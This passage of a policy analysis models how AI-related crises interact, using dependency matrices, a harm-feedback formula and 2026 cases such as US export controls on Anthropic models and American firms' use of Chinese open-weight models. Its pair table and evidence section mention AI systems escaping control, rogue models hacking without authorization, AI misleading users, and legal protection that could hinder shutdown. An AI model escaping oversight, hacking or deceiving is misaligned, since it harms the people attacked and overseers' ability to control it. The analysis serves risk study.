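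The first row is empty because screening DNA orders is worthwhile whoever has the newest model, just as chlorine tablets were a better choice than bottled water for the port city whatever the flood agency did. A wide release, however, is safer if defenders are ready, if agents have limits, and if somebody can withdraw the model. The power to withdraw it depends in turn on how the company released it, since an order to withdraw is useless once anyone can download a copy. Decisions about agents and legal protection also depend on each other. A law against deleting an AI system makes letting it act freely a bigger commitment, and the law is riskier if the system already acts freely.

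The next step is to reorder the matrix so that as many marks as possible lie below the diagonal, where a mark means that a decision depends on an earlier one. The table is already in this order. Two marks remain above the diagonal, one for each pair of decisions that depend on each other: agents and protection, and release and withdrawal. People would have to consider each pair together but could make the other decisions one after another.

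These marks are judgements, and adding one could change the result. Suppose a regulator thinks that widely available agents need tighter limits. The decision about agents then depends on the decision about release, and the two pairs merge into a block of four. Two experts who disagree about one link may therefore disagree about the structure of the whole problem, so it helps to write the links down.

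### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) explains why people can often study the parts of a complex system separately even when everything in it is connected. Simon imagined a building with well-insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature varies from place to place, it soon evens out among the cubicles within a room but takes much longer to even out between rooms. What happens in one room is therefore almost independent of the other rooms in the short run, and in the long run they affect it mostly through their average temperatures rather than the temperature of each cubicle.

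Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*. If AI challenges have this structure, lawmakers can work on legal protection for AI systems this year without following every software patch, though in ten years they may need to know broadly how secure computers have become. The matrix alone can't show whether AI challenges are structured this way, because an × doesn't indicate how strong a link is or how fast it works. For each pair of challenges, one also has to ask whether harm spills over, whether responders draw on the same resources, whether the best response to one depends on the response to the other, and whether a disturbance spreads between them faster than people can respond.

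### How much harm do crises pass on?

Suppose the port city's flood and infection would each harm 100 people on their own. Every 100 people harmed by the flood lead to 10 more infections in crowded shelters, and every 100 infections lead to 10 more flood injuries because sick crews leave their pumps. The extra infections and injuries then lead to more of each other, so each crisis ends up harming about 111 people.

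Let *h* be the harm each crisis would do alone, *m* the fraction of its harm that it passes on to the other, and *H* the final harm from each. Then *H* = *h* + *mH*, which gives

*H* = *h* / (1 − *m*).

With more crises, each receives harm from all the others. If each of *n* equal crises passes a fraction *m* of its harm to every other one, the final harm from each is *h* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*m*). The table shows this final harm as a multiple of the crisis's original harm.

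| Fraction passed to each other crisis | Two crises | Five crises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 10 | No limit |

With five crises, the formula gives unlimited growth in harm once *m* reaches 0.25. Real harm can't exceed what there is to lose, and people change their behaviour long before that point. The formula is therefore better for comparing links than for predicting total harm. It suggests that someone who checks five challenges in pairs and finds every link fairly weak may still miss a serious problem.

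If the flood and the infection each pass on 0.9 of their harm to the other, both reach 1,000, and most of that harm comes from the feedback between them. If the flood still passes on 0.9 but the infection passes nothing back, the flood stays at 100 and the infection reaches 190. If the infection passes back 0.1, they reach about 121 and 209. A city can therefore prevent most of the growth by weakening the effect in either direction, and can choose whichever is cheaper.

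How fast harm crosses the link also matters. At *m* = 0.9, a crisis that starts at 100 reaches 190 after harm crosses the link once, 271 after two crossings, and 469 after five. The city has time to break the link before the total approaches 1,000 if each crossing takes a month, but probably not if each takes an hour.

Own-unit bias can distort an agency's priorities more when crises are connected by many weak links than by one strong link. With two crises and *m* = 0.9, preventing one initial flood injury prevents ten cases of harm in total, 5.3 of them flood injuries, so a flood agency that cares only about floods still sees more than half the benefit. With five crises and *m* = 0.2, preventing one initial case prevents five in total, but only 1.7 of them are in the agency's own crisis, so it sees about a third of the benefit.

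People can safely ignore the weak links between blocks in a nearly decomposable system only while each block is well under control. Suppose four crises form two pairs, and each crisis passes 50% of its harm to its partner and 2% to each crisis in the other pair. Without the links between pairs, each crisis would double; with them, it grows to 2.17 times its original size. But if each crisis passes 90% of its harm to its partner, the same weak links raise the growth from 10 times to 16.7 times.

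### Polycrisis research

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) examines how crises in several global systems become entangled. In its framework, a crisis begins when a fast trigger combines with slow stresses and pushes a system out of its established equilibrium. The paper describes three ways several systems can reach a crisis together. With common stresses, the same pressure weakens all of them. In a domino effect, a crisis in one system sets off a crisis in another. With inter-systemic feedbacks, the crises keep making one another worse.

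Only the feedbacks produce the loop in the formula above. A domino effect is spillover in one direction. With common stresses alone, *m* can be zero. Rapid AI progress looks most like a common stress. It could produce better bioweapons, more convincing propaganda and possible digital minds in the same few years, even if none of these made the others worse. In that case their harms would add up instead of multiplying, but the same officials would still have to divide their attention among them.

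The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) presents the framework in two kinds of diagram. A domino diagram places stresses, triggers and crises along a timeline, and a feedback diagram shows the cycles through which a polycrisis can amplify itself. Both would help the port city trace how a flood reaches the hospital. They are less suited to the shelter example, where the health department's best choice depends on a decision nobody has made yet, so a decision matrix is useful to add.

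Homer-Dixon acknowledges that a backlash against the word "polycrisis" is well under way, but replies that the idea can motivate research into how global crises interact. The Cascade Institute is collaborating on a special journal issue that includes a commentary on three debates about the concept.

One reason for doubt is that almost any two crises are connected in some way, so finding a connection proves little unless someone also estimates its size. Another is that crises can reduce each other's harm. A wave of AI-assisted fraud, for example, might make companies slower to hand work to AI, which would save some jobs. If each of two crises reduces the other by 30% of its own harm, *m* is −0.3 and each shrinks to 77% of its original size. These are good reasons not to infer tight coupling from a long list of crises, but they matter less if one estimates each link separately and allows for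 negative ones.

### Five challenges in ten pairs

The table provisionally classifies each pair. "Evidence" means that an event has already shown the link operating, and "judgement" means that the link is only plausible.

| Challenges | How one could affect the other | Does one best response depend on the other? | Likely speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive technologies and concentration of power | Danger gives a government reasons to control AI models | Yes | Days | Evidence |
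| Destructive technologies and AI takeover | An AI system that escapes control could attack computers | Yes | Hours or days | Some evidence of unauthorized hacking; the rest is judgement |
| Destructive technologies and epistemic disruption | False reports make an attack harder to recognize | Slightly | Hours | Judgement |
| Destructive technologies and digital minds | Security limits could restrict how AI systems live and act | Slightly | Years | Judgement |
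| AI takeover and concentration of power | Central control might stop an AI system but give a few people too much power | Yes | Unknown | Judgement |
| AI takeover and epistemic disruption | People who rely on AI for information may not notice that it misleads them | Yes | Months or years | Judgement |
| AI takeover and digital minds | Legal protection could make it harder to shut a system down | Yes | Years | Judgement |
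| Concentration of power and epistemic disruption | Whoever controls popular models can influence what people learn | Yes | Months or years | Judgement |
| Concentration of power and digital minds | Someone who owns many AI systems with legal rights could gain influence through them | Yes | Years | Judgement |
| Epistemic disruption and digital minds | Chatbots could persuade people that they are conscious, or that they aren't | Slightly | Months or years | Judgement |

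Only two of the ten rows have supporting evidence, and in both the destructive technology is hacking. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner mentions numerous recently disclosed incidents of rogue AI models hacking. Those incidents connect loss of control to computer attacks, but they aren't examples of a takeover.

Shared resources could connect all ten pairs. A legislature that spends the autumn on hacking has less time for digital minds, and relatively few people understand the most advanced models well enough to advise on either. This is also a judgement. Competition for these resources matters most if the challenges come in rapid succession, because they would then queue for officials' attention, as at the mayor's office.

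### Three weeks in June

Most of the evidence for the table's first row comes from a single episode in 2026. In April, the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose strong hacking abilities alarmed the US government. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for the most capable models and stated that the order authorized no licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, restricting who could receive them.

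The order applied to any foreign national, in or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). It took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check everyone's nationality, and the public lost access to both models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

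Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that it disrupted customers everywhere. Probably few of those customers had anything to do with hacking, but they all depended on the same model, so one order could interrupt all of their work. Their losses would have depended on how easily they could switch to another company's model.

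There are also signs that decisions interact. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the partners had to be vetted. On 8 July, Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch. Conner is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI was already discussing its plans with the government and might have agreed to the limit anyway.

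The change also came faster than the institutions that might have reviewed it could act. When Conner wrote the Center for American Progress article, Congress had not yet held hearings, and the administration had finished its framework in early August but not published it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. By this report's definition, the link from hacking risk to executive power was therefore tight in June.

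However, the legal order did more to make the coupling tight than anything about AI itself. A requirement to give notice or let a court review the order first would have slowed it down. The episode is also weak evidence about whether the government was right. Transformer calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Conner criticizes the secrecy but accepts that another administration might have taken similar action, and thinks the president may need a temporary power to restrict models.

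Also, the evidence shows only that danger increased the government's power. Nobody has shown that this power then increased the danger, though it might if officials came to rely on controlling a few companies and neglected other defences. Without that link back, the arithmetic gives a domino effect rather than a feedback loop.

### Chinese models in American products

An *open-weight* model is one that anyone can run by downloading its numerical parameters. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of such models from China. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the report's examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.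 According to the committees, companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American systems.

This dependence grows slowly but may be hard to reverse. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that other companies buy. The House Homeland Security Committee says replacing such a model can take months. It compares the situation with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small carriers kept buying after a House committee warned about it in 2012. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

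If a flaw in one widely used model became public, attackers might exploit it in days, while the companies using the model needed months to replace it. That would be tight coupling, even though the dependence took years to develop. But the comparison with Huawei may mislead, because a company can sometimes patch a flaw or put a filter in front of a model without replacing it, and companies that use several models may be able to switch quickly. The committees complain that much of the use is hard to track, so nobody knows how many essential services share a model.

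The report describes a second problem, which doesn't depend on adoption. In September, an American developer found that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model. Around the end of September, somebody broke into several large South Korean banks within days, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

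The South Korean banks could have been attacked without using any Chinese AI themselves, so the attacks are evidence that hacking tools spread quickly, not that dependence on Chinese models is dangerous. The committees have reason to present the two problems as one threat, since they want to limit the use of these models. But the problems need different responses, because removing a Chinese model from a delivery app doesn't stop a thief from downloading it.

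The two events in 2026 may also affect each other. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restricting American models could help Chinese companies develop and sell competing ones. If customers who lose an American model turn to a Chinese one, the response to one problem makes the other worse. The best American policy also depends on which models are available elsewhere. Holding back a model for five months gives defenders five months to prepare if nobody else has an equivalent, but almost no time if one is already public.

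Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. This supports the marks connecting release and withdrawal in the matrix.

### Is AI too slow to cause fast crises?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think much of the alarm about AI's speed is mistaken. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, because researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to build products with it, and then people have to change how they work. Each step has its own limits, which faster progress in the laboratory doesn't remove.

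Their main historical example is electricity. Factories needed nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to become much more productive, because owners had to rearrange whole buildings and retrain their workers. For AI, they cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

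A later guide to AI as Normal Technology stresses that having access to a product isn't the same as using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. A majority of doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing notes. Only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow spread and the speed limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a much faster pace, and one chapter presents a scenario in which a century of progress takes a decade. At ten times the present speed, 20 years' worth of new technology would arrive in the two years a law might take to pass. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that new technology does little until people use it, but their adoption figures are now old. By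 late 2026 the House committees had found Chinese models in use at companies ranging from Silicon Valley startups to the Fortune 500, although they didn't measure how much work the models did.

This dispute is about how long AI takes to become part of ordinary work, not how fast trouble spreads afterwards. Factories took decades to adopt electricity, but a power cut now stops them immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Markets had adopted such trading gradually, and after the crash regulators added circuit breakers to interrupt trading. Slow adoption gives people time to design safer connections, but it doesn't ensure that they will.

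Attackers are also an exception to slow adoption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company before causing harm. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. Their argument about these dangers depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Software has been better than people at finding security flaws for years, and defenders used it to fix their own systems.

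They think the same can happen again if governments pay for it. Companies could offer rewards for reporting flaws, and hospitals could get help testing their systems. Biological attacks also require materials, equipment and practical skill, so sellers of synthetic DNA have a chance to stop them. This is a good reason to split "destructive technologies" into cyber and biological threats. A stolen hacking tool can work within hours, but someone with instructions for a virus still has to make it, and each step gives other people time to intervene.

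Kapoor and Narayanan prefer these distributed defences to controlling who gets powerful AI, because control relies on a single chokepoint. If somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models, control fails everywhere at once. A hospital with secure computers, by contrast, is safer no matter who has the model. But a hospital can't easily pay for the protection it gives its neighbours, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has been poor at organizing this kind of work.

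*AI as Normal Technology* also describes a form of decision interaction among AI policies. It argues that defending against an uncontrollable superintelligence would mean concentrating power over AI, while defending against people who misuse AI means spreading power and making the technology widely available. Publishing powerful models helps with the second problem and may worsen the first. Many other policies help with both, including early-warning systems, accident reporting and whistleblower protection. Officials can adopt them without settling the dispute, so these policies belong with the empty rows of the matrix.

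Narayanan and Kapoor recommend proceeding cautiously, and being ready to change course, with policies that help only if AI is a normal technology, such as encouraging open models. That advice is hard to follow with open models, because nobody can recall one after publication. It is more convincing for another policy on their list, having several regulators instead of one, because a government can merge them later.

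They also think nobody has good grounds for putting a probability on an AI catastrophe, and the same is true of *m* for most of the pairs above. It can still be useful to ask how large *m* would have to be to change a decision. If two challenges are equally serious, an official who ignores the link underestimates the harm by 10% when *m* is 0.1 and by 50% when it is 0.5. Whether *m* is 0.05 or 0.1 may therefore make no difference to the decision.

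### What would change the classification?

On present evidence, the five challenges don't form one tightly coupled system. Hacking, the release of models and executive power are closely linked and can affect one another quickly. Engineered viruses probably give responders more time. Digital minds can wait for separate treatment in the short run, although decisions about legal protection may be hard to reverse. Nobody knows enough to say how fast the links to AI takeover would be, though people who expect AI to improve itself quickly would put it in the fast group.

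The table lists observations that should change this view.

| Link | It would look tighter if | It would look looser if |
|---|---|---|
| From new hacking abilities to attacks | Attackers regularly use a new ability before hospitals and utilities can install fixes | Defenders fix most flaws before attackers have a comparable model |
| From danger to executive control | The government withdraws another model without notice or review | Congress requires disclosure and court review, and customers can switch models in hours |
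| From open-weight models to essential services | Records show that many services depend on one model | Records show a mixture of models that operators can replace in days |
| From AI agents to legal protection | A court or legislature forbids shutting down some AI systems | The law protects AI systems but allows operators to pause them |
| From AI progress to everyday use | Organizations soon let each new model take serious decisions alone | People continue to check most serious decisions |

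Somebody first has to collect the records for the third row. According to Smalley, one of the House report's 12 recommendations is an AI bill of materials, which would list the models inside a product. With enough of these lists, a government could base a dependency matrix on records instead of guesses.

For the last row, Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption rate of new AI applications a key measure and plan an early-warning system to show when AI agents become capable enough to have large effects. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they also concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. Hours of use alone won't settle the question, because a model that works for ten minutes a day could still control a valve that a whole city depends on.

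A year without failures would be weak evidence that the links are loose, because people often discover a tight link only when something fails. An operator could learn more by switching off a model for an hour and recording what else stops working.
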